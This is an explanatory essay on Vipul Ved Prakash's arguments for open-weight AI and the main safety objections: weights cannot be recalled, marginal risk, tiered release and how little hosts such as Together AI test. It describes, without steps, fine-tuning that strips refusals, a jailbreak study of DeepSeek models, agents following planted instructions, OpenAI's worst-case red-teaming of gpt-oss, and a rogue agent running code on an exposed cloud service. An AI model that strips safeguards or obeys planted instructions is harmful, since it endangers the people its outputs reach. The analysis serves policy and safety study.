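# Vipul Ved Prakash's case for open-source AI: the criticisms and his replies

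## Who Prakash is and why he argues for open models

Vipul Ved Prakash is a New Delhi-born software engineer and entrepreneur who co-founded the San Francisco company Together AI in 2022 and is its chief executive. Together AI makes its money from AI models that anyone may download and modify, and Prakash argues publicly that businesses and societies should not depend on the proprietary models of OpenAI and Anthropic. People mainly worried about AI misuse often reach the opposite conclusion. This disagreement matters more as downloadable models improve. In June 2026 the Chinese startup Z.ai released one with abilities similar to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, according to *As companies race for cheaper AI options, this startup pitches a solution* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star.

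### From a spam filter to an AI cloud

Prakash was giving away code long before he worked on AI. His best-known early program, Vipul's Razor, was an open-source spam filter that relied on its users' reports. When one person marked a message as spam, the software computed a signature for it and shared that across the network so other people's filters could catch the next copy. (Antoine Buteau's *Lessons from Vipul Ved Prakash*, a web page of collected sayings, describes the method.) In 2001 he and Jordan Ritter, a co-founder of the music-sharing service Napster, started the anti-spam company Cloudmark. In an early 2024 Latent Space interview, *Cloud Intelligence at the speed of 5000 tok/s*, Prakash explained that Cloudmark had an open side and a commercial product built around it. Together AI similarly combines open work with a commercial business.

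Prakash also considers himself a cypherpunk, one of the programmers who treat strong cryptography as a defence of personal freedom. He once wrote an encryption program in the shape of a dolphin, which a retailer sold on T-shirts to protest laws restricting the export of cryptography.

His next company, Topsy, built a search engine for social media. According to Milken Institute's *Vipul Ved Prakash*, he founded it in 2007 and Apple bought it in 2013. He then spent about five years at Apple, working on search and machine learning. Prakash told Latent Space that his team there had two systems for answering questions. One used conventional search techniques, was extremely complicated and did not work very well. The other was a neural network that the team wrote in a week, and its performance astonished him. When researchers later published the scaling laws, which describe how models improve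 as they grow, he saw in them "almost a new era of computing".

Prakash started Together AI in June 2022 with four academics: Ce Zhang, Chris Ré, Percy Liang and Tri Dao. Zhang became chief technology officer. Dao, now chief scientist, wrote FlashAttention, an algorithm that makes models run faster.

The company buys and rents AI chips and runs models on them for customers. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference, and the company charges for it by the token, a piece of text about three-quarters of an English word long. Customers can also pay for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further to do a particular job better, or rent the chips to train a model of their own. Other developers make most of the models. On 5 November 2026, for instance, Together AI added Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per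 million output tokens (*Changelog*, 2026). It had made the same model available for fine-tuning a day earlier.

### Open weights, open source and hosting

A trained model is a very long list of numbers called weights, and whoever has them can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, so everyone else has to use the developer's service or a partner's. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them and change them. Strictly defined, "open-source AI" also requires enough code and enough information about the training data for an outsider to study the model and rebuild it.

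Prakash uses "open-weights" and "open-source" interchangeably, as does the press. In a single answer in July 2026, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Together AI positions open-weight AI models as the enterprise moat* (2026), he spoke of a stampede towards "open-weights models" and then of the tokens passing through "open-source models".

Together AI has itself released something close to open source in the strict sense. Zhang told Latent Space that the project, RedPajama, started because Meta had described the recipe for its Llama model's training data in some detail but had not published the data. Together AI followed the recipe as best it could, put the resulting dataset online, and also released models under the RedPajama name. The European Open Source AI Index's *RedPajama* records both the public training data and a permissive licence, Apache 2.0. A second version of the dataset had 30 trillion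 tokens and came with about forty ready-made quality measures so users could choose their own filters. Most of the well-known models the company now hosts come as weights without the training data.

Much of the argument over safety depends on whether a critic means releasing a model's weights or hosting the model. A developer who releases weights publishes a file. Copies spread, and the people who have them need no further permission to use them. The hardware can be modest. Together AI advised users that a single Nvidia 3090, a graphics card for home computers, was enough for a light form of fine-tuning on its smaller RedPajama model. A host keeps the model on its own machines, and customers send in text and get text back. The host can filter that traffic, close an account or stop offering the model.

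Only some of the safeguards that AI companies use to prevent harm apply to downloaded copies of a model. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes its weights, so downloaded copies also refuse them, though fine-tuning can weaken this behavior. The host's input and output filters and account monitoring don't cover those copies. If Together AI stopped serving a model, its customers would lose access through Together AI, but anyone with a downloaded copy could keep using it.

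A small dispute over RedPajama shows how little a developer can enforce after release. Together AI's *RedPajama INCITE Instruct 7B v0.1*, the description that accompanied one of the models, made responsible use the end user's job and said illegal or unethical use was "strictly prohibited". In *Prohibited misuse*, posted on Hugging Face, the website where developers share models, Aspie96 asked who prohibited it, since the licence did not. The question was fair, because Apache 2.0 contains no ban on unethical use and Together AI had no way to shut the model off.

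### What he says openness is for

Prakash's best-known line on open models is that AI is the most important technology humans will build, and that it is "a huge risk if the best models are closed" and one or two companies control them. Buteau credits the words to Forbes India. The original is probably Naini Thaker's 2025 profile of Prakash, which Wikipedia's *Together AI* lists among its references. The wording here is second-hand, and Buteau is not a reliable source, because many of the entries are paraphrases and at least one attribution looks wrong. Buteau credits the Latent Space interview with the idea that transparency is society's only mechanism for keeping AI in line with diverse human values, but nothing like it appears in the transcript. The "huge risk" line, however, is in quotation marks and fits what Prakash has said elsewhere.

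When Together AI announced new funding in November 2023, Prakash told the press that "open source is the future of AI", Analytics India Magazine reported. A few months later he told Latent Space that the company was about "open and independent AI systems" that their users own. He said the big labs had built platforms for their own models, and Together AI was a platform for everything else. AIM Research's undated article *We Believe in an Open Future* quotes him calling open and decentralised alternatives to closed systems "crucial for business and society".

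Prakash seldom spells out exactly what goes wrong if two companies control the best models. His most concrete remark concerns customers who fear depending on a supplier. With OpenAI and Anthropic preparing to sell shares to the public, he told the New York Times in July 2026, "a lot of other companies are thinking of a future without them". That is a sensible worry for a business, but it is much narrower than the danger to society that the Forbes India quotation suggests.

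Some people who share Prakash's dislike of concentrated power think openness is the wrong remedy. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, argued in an AI Now Institute publication (2026) that open-source AI offers "rhetorical reassurance" against concentration in the industry and cannot deliver what its advocates promise. She traces American power in AI to the infrastructure of the big platform companies. On that view, a free copy of the weights changes little, because running a large model still takes chips and data centres that few firms have. Whittaker was criticizing a political habit of mind, and Prakash does not seem to have replied.

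Prakash came closest to answering this two years earlier, when he told Latent Space that Together AI operated outside the largest cloud companies and had pieced together its computing from data centres around the world. He also recalled that he and Ré had begun with the price of building models. Developers trained them on a subset of the web, so nobody had much of an advantage in data. The obstacle was capital, and more efficient systems would reduce how much was needed. This meets part of Whittaker's objection, since cheaper computing lets more organisations enter the field. But the chips in those data centres were mostly Nvidia's, and Nvidia was also an investor in Together AI. Open weights reduce dependence on the companies that develop models much more than on those that supply the machines.

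His second argument, about control, is more developed, and by July 2026 it had become his main theme. At the RAISE conference in Paris that month, he told theCUBE, SiliconANGLE's video channel, that customers can run an open-weight model wherever they like and under their own security and compliance rules. They can adapt the model to their data and keep the result as intellectual property. They can also build a harness, the software loop that feeds a model its tasks and tools, and swap models inside it at almost no cost. With a closed model, he said, companies fear they are handing competitors a blueprint of how their business works.

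The argument is strongest for a company that runs the weights on its own machines, because its data can stay in-house. Many of Together AI's customers instead send their text to Together AI. Prakash assured them, "You are not sharing your data with a company that trains models", but his own conference biography, HumanX's *Vipul Ved Prakash*, credits the company with building "frontier open-source models". He presumably meant companies that might train on a customer's data and then compete with that customer. He also promised "complete control" over what happens to the data. In November 2026 the company notified customers, in Together AI's *Security event* (2026), that some prompts they had sent to its shared inference service in June and July, the weeks around the interview, had leaked. A leak is not the same as training on customers' data, and a closed provider could suffer one too, but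 customers who rent an open model from a host still have to trust the host. Only users who run the weights themselves get the full benefit of control, and no host can supervise what they do.

Prakash also argues that open models are cheaper. He put the price gap between closed and open models at six to sixty times, and told the New York Times that the cost of closed models was reducing companies' profit margins. He based the range on what he sees among customers, and it doesn't account for whether the cheaper model does the job as well.

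His colleague Charles Zedlewski, the chief product officer, made a somewhat different case. He argued that AI will move towards open source, as browsers, operating systems and databases did. In *The Frontier is Open*, Zedlewski (2025) added that open models let developers practise distillation, training one model on another's outputs, without fear of breaking a closed developer's terms. He also conceded that closed models still led in reasoning and in handling images and sound. The post does not discuss misuse.

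The company doesn't open everything it makes, either. In a fuller transcript of the 2024 interview, Latent Space's *Building an open AI company*, the founders were asked how many of their tricks for fast inference they would publish. They said that they released whatever was widely useful but kept part of the software back, because having the best version gave them a competitive advantage. So Prakash defends open models and open research with a commercial layer on top, much like the arrangement at Cloudmark.

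### What he has said about safety

Prakash's clearest statement about how to think about advanced AI takes up about a minute at the end of the hour-long Latent Space interview. Asked for the most interesting unsolved question in AI, he answered that people lacked a framework for thinking about a world with advanced intelligent systems in it. He said the prevailing picture was a kind of doomerism that drew on "dystopian science fiction and Terminator". He wanted experts in the field to offer something positive, or at least realistic, because the industry needed a roadmap.

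This complaint is about stories in which machines turn on people. It does not address the more ordinary fear that a criminal will download a capable model and train away its refusals. Global Indian also quotes a broader remark, without a date or an occasion, in which he says that "Human societies have absorbed new disruptive technologies over millennia" and that AI will be no exception. That may be true, but a person can believe it and still want some weights kept private while societies adapt.

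The misuse of his own company's models came up at least once, in the RedPajama thread. Someone closed the discussion, a participant objected that the question had gone unanswered, and a member of Together AI then responded. Prakash's Hugging Face profile, *Vipul Ved Prakash*, lists the thread under his activity, which suggests that he took part but doesn't show what he said.

His other appearances also seem to focus on the commercial case, judging by the organisers' descriptions. The podcast Grit divided its July 2024 episode with him into eighteen chapters. "Open vs. closed AI" got about three minutes, and no chapter was devoted to safety. In April 2026 he spoke at the HumanX conference in San Francisco about choosing between open and closed models. The session covered performance, cost, long-term control and "risk", a term that could mean many things. At RAISE that July he spoke for twenty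 minutes with Josh Wolfe of Lux Capital, an early investor in Together AI. Together AI's *RAISE Summit* lists his themes as cost, data sovereignty and flexible infrastructure. The exception is an undated episode with Clara Shih, Ask More of AI's *Reinventing Cloud Compute for GPUs feat. Vipul Ved Prakash (Together AI)*, whose description ends with a promise to consider "ethical implications". Descriptions are weak evidence of what people actually say, and Prakash may have gone further in some of these conversations, but no detailed reply from him on misuse has come to light.

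Three criticisms bear on his position. The first is that nobody can recall weights after release, so anyone who means harm can keep a copy and strip out its refusals. How much this matters depends on marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, existing open models or other tools. The second is that hosts do too little safety testing of the models they sell access to. Third, critics suspect that companies with a financial stake in open models praise the benefits and leave out the dangers. These criticisms are about developers who release weights, hosts as a group and the industry's lobbying, and no prominent critic appears to have addressed Prakash by name.

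## The objection that released weights cannot be recalled

Software companies routinely fix mistakes after release, but a developer who publishes a model's weights gives up most ways of doing so. This is the main safety argument against open release. Critics direct it at developers, especially those with the most capable models. It concerns Together AI mostly as a host and supporter of open weights.

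*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) gave an early and thorough version of this objection. If the developer finds a serious flaw after release, it can take down its download page and publish a repaired version, but copies elsewhere keep working and nobody has to install the repair. Users of ordinary software generally want updates because updates protect them, but a safety update to a model often removes an ability, so anyone who wants that ability has a reason to keep the old version. The developer also can't see what people do with their copies. They can remove the model's refusals and, with suitable data and more expertise, train it in new harmful skills.

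Cost offers little protection against misuse once weights are released, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without paying to train it. Seger and colleagues estimated that training Meta's largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million, while answering a 750-word prompt cost between 0.2 and 6 cents.

They concluded that open-sourcing had done more good than harm up to that point, and that the models of 2023 arguably did not pose the most extreme dangers. They expected that some later models would, and thought developers should keep those closed, at least at first. The paper's discussion mentions Together AI only in a list of labs that had released large models.

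None of this requires machines to turn on people, the kind of story Prakash complained about to Latent Space. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) concentrated on misuse and accidents. They deliberately left loss of control off their list of risks because they saw no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes it worse. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, produced the framework jointly with Z.ai, which releases open-weight models itself.

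### Kimi K3 and the talk of a ban

In July 2026 the argument moved into American politics. The Chinese company Moonshot unveiled its Kimi K3 model on 17 July and planned to release the weights by the 27th, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Demand was so heavy that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions within three days. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and that the Trump administration was weighing action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese labs. A year earlier, the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese labs on its Entity List, which would in effect have barred American companies from using the labs' models without a licence (SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against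 blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026)).

On 29 July Together AI announced that K3 was running on its service and called it the largest open model to date. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. That is forty times as many as the Llama 2 model whose costs Seger and colleagues estimated, so few criminals could run K3 at home. For this reason, Tse and colleagues think the direct danger from the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced groups. But one such group can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, which anyone with the hardware can then run.

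On 27 July, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that his company, which keeps its models closed, had never asked for a ban on using Chinese open models. He acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition. He argued that banning American businesses from using the models would not stop the people he worries about, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has, and he thinks it would hardly matter in that case whether the weights were public.

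On misuse, though, Amodei made much the same argument as Seger and colleagues. Developers find it very hard to apply guardrails to open models or monitor their use, and they can't withdraw the weights. He wants governments to require safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* calls this position ambiguous, with some justification. Amodei praised open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities", but the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. The effect of his position depends largely on what happens to a model that fails the test, which he doesn't specify in the main text of his post. An open developer has fewer ways to respond to a bad result than a closed developer, who could add filters and monitoring. A strict enough testing rule could therefore keep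 the strongest open models off the market even without an explicit ban.

### The reply that Together AI signed

Prakash gave his interview to theCUBE shortly before K3 appeared, and in SiliconANGLE's account he talked about cost, control and ownership of data. He said that Together AI had gone from serving 30 billion tokens a month to more than 400 trillion in nine months. That growth is a good reason to take seriously the harm a ban could do, but it is irrelevant to whether anyone can undo a bad release. Prakash does not appear to have publicly answered the objection that released weights cannot be recalled.

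Prakash's company, Together AI, signed an open letter that responds to this objection, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, shared a version with 25 signatories on 24 July in his first post on X. Together AI was not among them, but it appears on a longer version with the same date and more than 200 names. Google and OpenAI also joined late. Signing a letter that others have already published is weaker evidence of a company's thinking than a statement of its own, but this letter is the nearest thing to a reply from Together AI.

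The signatories concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they reject prohibition as the remedy. They argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and respond to threats. Outside researchers can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. Closed models can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect, and they may be breached or misused. Relying on a handful of them creates single points of failure, which is close to Prakash's own worry about one or two companies controlling the best models.

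The point about single failures is a good reason to have several suppliers, and open models make that easier. The point about breaches is weaker, because stolen weights are dangerous once copies circulate beyond anyone's control, and an open release creates that situation on the first day. Seger and colleagues recall that Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and the weights leaked within about a week. Keeping a model closed therefore doesn't guarantee that its weights stay private, but that doesn't make publishing them just as safe.

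The signatories also ask for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is sensible for most products, because a manufacturer can react once harm appears. With released weights, the harm may become clear only after copies have spread. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel made this point in *Beyond the Binary* (2025), warning against treating the absence of catastrophic misuse so far as evidence of safety. Still, a developer who had to rule out every conceivable harm would never release anything, so it is more useful to ask how much harm a particular release is likely to add.

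### How much a release adds

The standard treatment of that question is *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). Percy Liang, who co-founded Together AI with Prakash, is one of its 25 authors. The paper isn't a company statement, since it lists Liang under Stanford University and carries a note that the views are not necessarily those of anyone's employer. But it deals with misuse far more closely than anything Prakash has said on record.

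Kapoor and colleagues accept that release is irreversible, and ask how large the marginal risk is. Their method has six steps:

1. Name the threat and the people who would carry it out.
2. Establish how much of that risk exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the addition.
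6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They said the gaps made these studies insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk, but did not make the studies wrong.

The fifth step is where the letter's claim about defenders belongs, and the answer varies a great deal from one harm to another.

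The claim is strongest for software flaws. A company can use an open model to find and fix weaknesses in its own code before an attacker finds them. A fix usually solves the problem completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk here to be low. They knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully used open models to automate the search for flaws. They also assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and would invest in using them.

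That judgement dates from early 2024, and models have improved much since. The assumption about investment also matters, because a company gains nothing from a model's ability to find flaws if it never searches its own code. Kapoor and colleagues note that a defender has to guard against every flaw, since an attacker needs only one that works.

Keeping models closed wouldn't remove the problem, though. The developer of a closed model can monitor its customers, but it may struggle to tell attackers from defenders because both search for software flaws. The letter's argument holds up fairly well for this kind of harm, as long as defenders find and fix the flaws.

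Biological weapons are the hard case. Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly weaponise a virus able to cause a pandemic, using widely available materials. Defending against the virus would take years even if it went as well as Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines. A defender with the same model might design a vaccine sooner, but would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it. The measures that would help most, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, don't require the defender to have the attacker's model.

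This is a prediction, and Amodei himself says that testing should settle it. The early evidence was reassuring. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which language models gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for a biological attack, and added that information might not be the main obstacle. Rishi Bommasani, one of the paper's lead authors, told Tech Brew (2024) that October that he had seen nothing that materially strengthened the evidence of marginal biological risk, though he mentioned OpenAI's new o1 model as one to watch. Those judgements concern models much weaker than K3. By mid-2025, Özcan and colleagues note, Anthropic had flagged its closed Opus 4 model as a potentially high risk for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's open-weight R1 was outscoring it on general benchmarks. Such benchmarks don't measure knowledge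 of weapons, but the gap in general ability between closed and open models had clearly become small.

The letter's argument fails for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk here, and reported that people had already used open image models to make vast numbers of these images. Many of the models run on a phone or a laptop. Giving a victim the same model does not help her. Platforms can remove the images, and authorities can pursue those who distribute versions built for the purpose, but the general models have already been released, and people will go on misusing them even if every future model is safer. The letter's signatories want protections tied to demonstrated harms, but they do not mention this one.

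### Testing the worst version

A developer can't control what happens to a model after release, but it can find out beforehand how bad the result might be. OpenAI tried this in 2025 before publishing gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did what a well-equipped attacker might do and trained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they used tasks related to creating threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they used capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into practice systems. They then compared the altered versions with other open and closed models.

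The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" risk level in both fields. Compared with other open models, it might have raised biological capability slightly. OpenAI, which went on to release the weights, reports in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that another open model already scored at or near the same level on most of the biology tests.

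This was the right experiment, because it measured how dangerous an attacker could make the model, even if the released version refused harmful requests. It also shows that irreversibility alone doesn't settle whether to release a model, since a developer doesn't need to be able to recall it if even the worst version is not very dangerous. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, objected that OpenAI had judged itself by its own framework with no outside oversight. They wrote that hundreds of versions without safeguards appeared after the release, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba soon published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

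Another weakness of comparing a release with existing open models is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Marginal risk is therefore a poor measure for deciding where a series of releases should stop, though it is a good one for judging a single release. If each of ten releases raised the risk by 2 per cent over the one before, each would look harmless on its own, but together they would raise it by almost 22 per cent. Tse and colleagues warn about this accumulation and advise developers to review the overall trend periodically.

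Better safeguards would help more if they lasted, but so far most don't. Tse and colleagues, reviewing the research up to 2026, report that a small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training, and that users sometimes weaken it by accident. Some developers have tried to remove dangerous knowledge from finished models. Their methods have tended to hide the knowledge instead, and in some cases further training on as few as ten unrelated examples brought it back.

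The most durable approach is to remove hazardous material from the training data. In the studies Tse and colleagues reviewed, models trained this way resisted later tampering far better than others and performed as well on unrelated tasks. But a user can still give the model the missing information, for example through a search tool, and researchers don't yet know which training material produces which ability. Filtering also seems better suited to biology than to hacking, because finding a software flaw to fix it takes much the same knowledge as finding it to exploit it.

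Some researchers are more hopeful. Stephen Casper, who works on making safeguards harder to remove, argued in the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that methods for meaningfully reducing the risks already exist. Amodei mentioned promising work by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in separable modules. The letter's signatories are probably right that outside researchers will speed up this work. But the improvements go into future models, and anyone who prefers an old model can keep it.

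### Releasing in tiers

Several groups favor options between publishing everything and banning open models. Özcan and colleagues propose that developers test a model first, then open it to the degree that the results justify. Most models would still be free for anyone to download. The riskiest would go only to researchers with a verified identity and purpose, much as UK Biobank controls access to medical data. Others could experiment with those models in a closed environment without receiving the weights.

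Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A green model gets a full release, provided its risk stays acceptable even after malicious changes. A yellow model gets a restricted or gradual release, and a red one stays unreleased until the developer has evaluated it again. They set a lower danger threshold for open models than for closed ones because an open developer can't rely on monitoring to catch what testing missed. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners examined the model first, other users then got access through a service, and the company published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

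Such a scheme would preserve most of what Prakash values. A business could still run cheap green-zone models on its own machines and adapt them to its data. It might wait longer for the weights of the strongest models, or never get them. The letter that Together AI signed warns against "premature restrictions", but neither Prakash nor his company seems to have said whether tiers would count as such.

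The scheme also has practical problems. Restricted downloads can leak, as LLaMA did. Seger and colleagues pointed out that a developer who releases slowly may lose customers to one who doesn't, unless regulation binds both. Amodei thinks testing would work only if it were global and included China, which he considers possible for biological weapons. Z.ai's part in writing the framework slightly supports his view, though nothing obliges other developers to follow it. Testers will also sometimes be wrong. If a model is found to belong in the red zone after its weights are public, Tse and colleagues can only recommend that everyone else strengthen their defences.

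## The objection that hosts do too little safety testing

Hosts can stop offering a model even after its weights are released. So a critic who accepts that the weights can't be recalled can still ask why hosts don't test models before offering them or monitor more closely how customers use them.

This objection applies to hosts in general, and Together AI is a prominent one, but hardly anyone has put it to the company directly. Stanford CRFM's post *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) comes closest. It names Together as a distributor of other developers' models and raises the question of how far those developers' rules carry over to such firms. Recent criticism of American hosts has mostly been about China. In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick (2026) name Together AI, Baseten and Fireworks as American companies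 that serve Chinese models on American chips, and worry that this spreads Chinese influence and earns money for Chinese labs.

### Who could test a hosted model

The developer knows most about how it trained the model and can test it before anyone else has it. It can publish the results in a system card, a document describing a model's abilities, risks and tests. Tencent (2026), for example, announced its Hy4 model on 4 November and said the weights and system cards would follow within days. But the developer doesn't see what a host's customers do with the model. The host sees the traffic and chooses which models to offer and with what settings. The customer knows what it is using the model for and builds the software around it.

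Hanna Foerster, a computer science researcher at Cambridge, told Hall in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (2026) that much of the danger lies in the harness, the software built around a model, because an agent that can run code can do far more than answer dangerous questions. A model's developer can't test a harness that its customers haven't written yet.

So each party has a reason to leave the testing to someone else. The host can cite the system card, and the customer may assume that a model on a commercial service has passed some kind of inspection.

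Together AI's terms of service, updated in May 2026, put most of the responsibility on the customer. Customers are responsible for their prompts and the model's output. They must also obey the licence of each outside model they use, which takes precedence if it conflicts with Together AI's terms. These clauses are ordinary for a cloud contract and settle who is to blame, but a small company that rents a model by the token can't find out whether the model would help someone make a pathogen.

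Closed models also reach customers through hosts. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* requires customers who use Anthropic's models through Amazon to follow Anthropic's usage policy. An open-weight model, by contrast, may have no such policy, as the RedPajama dispute showed.

Even where rules exist, outsiders can rarely tell whether anyone enforces them. Of the ten leading developers that Stanford CRFM examined in 2023, all published what they allowed and prohibited, but only three disclosed how they enforced those rules.

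An incident at another cloud company shows how host and customer can each leave safety to the other. A customer of Modal, which rents out computing power, left a service open to anyone on the internet, and a rogue AI agent used it to run code. Willison (2026) quotes a Reuters report in which Modal's technology chief said that the company's own platform had not been compromised. That can be true even if neither Modal nor its customer was monitoring the exposed service.

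### Why the host is a good place to check

The case for holding hosts responsible is strongest for the largest models, because so few people can run them alone. Stored at 4 bits each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 11.2 trillion bits, or 1.4 terabytes. Nvidia's B300, a current data-centre chip, has 288 gigabytes of memory, so:

1,400 GB ÷ 288 GB ≈ 4.9

The weights alone need five of these chips, and conversations in progress need more memory. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page matches the model to a Dell server built around B300s. Someone using home graphics cards like the Nvidia 3090, which has 24 gigabytes of memory, would need 59 of them.

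K3's design doesn't avoid this. For each token it uses only 16 of its 896 "experts" (separate blocks of weights), which saves a great deal of computation. But the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to be available. An owner willing to wait longer for the output could keep the weights in slower, cheaper memory.

Most people will pay a host instead of running the model themselves. Together AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), a guide for developers, gives a price of $15 per million output tokens, or roughly 750,000 words. Because the host lets almost anyone afford to use a model that few people could run, it seems fair to expect something of it in return.

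Besides filtering traffic and closing accounts, a host can wait to offer a model until it has tested how the model responds to dangerous requests. It can look for patterns across an account's requests, which helps detect users who split a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces. It can also ask for identification before allowing sensitive uses.

But many smaller models run on a home computer, and most of the sexual images discussed earlier can be made with models that size. Hosts also rent out bare chips. A customer who rents a cluster brings its own software and weights, so the host may never see a prompt. The host can still find out who the customer is. Feldgoise and colleagues describe a Commerce Department rule, issued in November 2026, against Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips outside China. A company that rents out chips can hardly follow such a rule without knowing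 its customers.

A strict host may also lose business to a lax one. Willison (2026) noted that seven providers were already selling K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter when the model's weights came out, most of them at Moonshot's own price. At least 16 hosts based outside China offer DeepSeek's latest model. Some hosts compete by offering fewer restrictions. For example, the website that carries NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) advertises "private, uncensored models" for finding software vulnerabilities before attackers do.

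A marketplace could set a common standard, however. OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three hosts after researchers found that some hosts were leaking data or breaking their own data policies. It also withdrew the "zero data retention" label, a promise not to store prompts, from 125 of the models offered by particular hosts, and it is now building its own recurring tests. These measures concerned privacy, but a marketplace that can demand proof of good data handling could also demand a basic safety test.

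### What Together AI does in public view

Together AI's terms prohibit using the service to communicate material that is libellous, obscene, pornographic or harmful to minors, that infringes intellectual property, or that could constitute or encourage a crime. They don't refer to a separate acceptable-use policy, and they don't mention biological weapons or cyberattacks on other people, though the clause on crime would cover most of that. The terms give the company grounds to act against almost any serious misuse, but they are less helpful to a security researcher who wants to know whether writing an exploit for a test is acceptable.

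The company may monitor use to check compliance, and it may suspend an account for a breach or to prevent a "credible risk of harm". How often it does either is not public. The terms ask customers to confirm that they are at least thirteen and to give accurate billing details with a valid payment method, but they don't mention verifying identity or asking what the customer plans to do. Larger customers sign separate order forms, and the company may learn more from those.

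Together AI also offers a tool for filtering. An April 2026 status notice in Pingoru's *Together AI incident* (2026) lists Llama Guard 4 among the models Together AI was running. Llama Guard is Meta's moderation model, which classifies prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. The notice doesn't show whether Together AI applies it to all traffic or only for customers who choose it. This matters because people with bad intentions won't turn on an optional filter.

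Together AI's launch material is mostly about capability, speed and price. The Kimi K3 guide has 35 rows of benchmark results on coding, office work, reasoning and vision, and none of them measures whether the model refuses dangerous requests or how easily a user can get around its refusals. The description of the company's post on Tencent Hy4 mentions two trials, in which the company had the model rebuild a chart from an image and write a browser game from one prompt. Plushcap's *Serving MiniMax-M3 for efficient inference*, a summary of another launch post, covers the engineering that made the model run fast. A further Together AI post, on the Kimi models, stresses benchmarks and a 99 per cent uptime guarantee.

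Together AI may test for safety without mentioning it in its launch posts, which are advertising. It might have good reasons to keep the results private, since a list of what gets past a model's refusals would help people who want to misuse it. But the company could say that it had run the tests without publishing the prompts. It ran and published its own coding comparisons in the K3 guide, but no comparable safety evaluation by the company is known.

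### What governments have tested and asked for

Government tests suggest that a host would find safety problems if it tested the models it offers. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models. With a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get around refusals, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also on average 12 times as likely as agents built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with.

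These figures are more than a year old and are weak evidence about K3 or Hy4. They also measure the models alone, not a complete service with the host's filters in place. A host could use such results to decide which models need a filter by default, and then check whether the filter works.

In November 2026 two U.S. House committees published a report on Chinese open-weight models. The investigation looked at American companies that build these models into consumer products and at how companies acquire them, according to the accompanying press release, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). The House Homeland Security Committee's foreword names Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, as the companies that supplied documents and briefings. All three use models in their own products, and none is a host like Together AI. The foreword's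 account of the investigation doesn't mention Together AI.

Its sharpest warning is about Zhipu, the Chinese company also known as Z.ai. NIST identified a Zhipu model as the open-weight model most capable of cyberattacks to date, and the chairmen write that anyone can remove its safeguards for "a few thousand dollars in compute". An attacker without a data centre would need to rent chips or use a fine-tuning service, and Together AI sells both. There is no evidence that anyone has used it this way, but a host that checked fine-tuning data for attempts to remove refusals would address a real gap.

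The report makes 12 recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists the main ones: an American open-weight programme, a standard for where models come from, an "AI bill of materials" that records which models a product contains, systematic evaluation of Chinese models, and a ban on those models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Hosts could help with several of these, since a host knows exactly which model answered each request and a company that buys finished software often doesn't. But the recommendations Smalley lists would fall mainly on government and on the companies that use the models, and none would legally require hosts to test.

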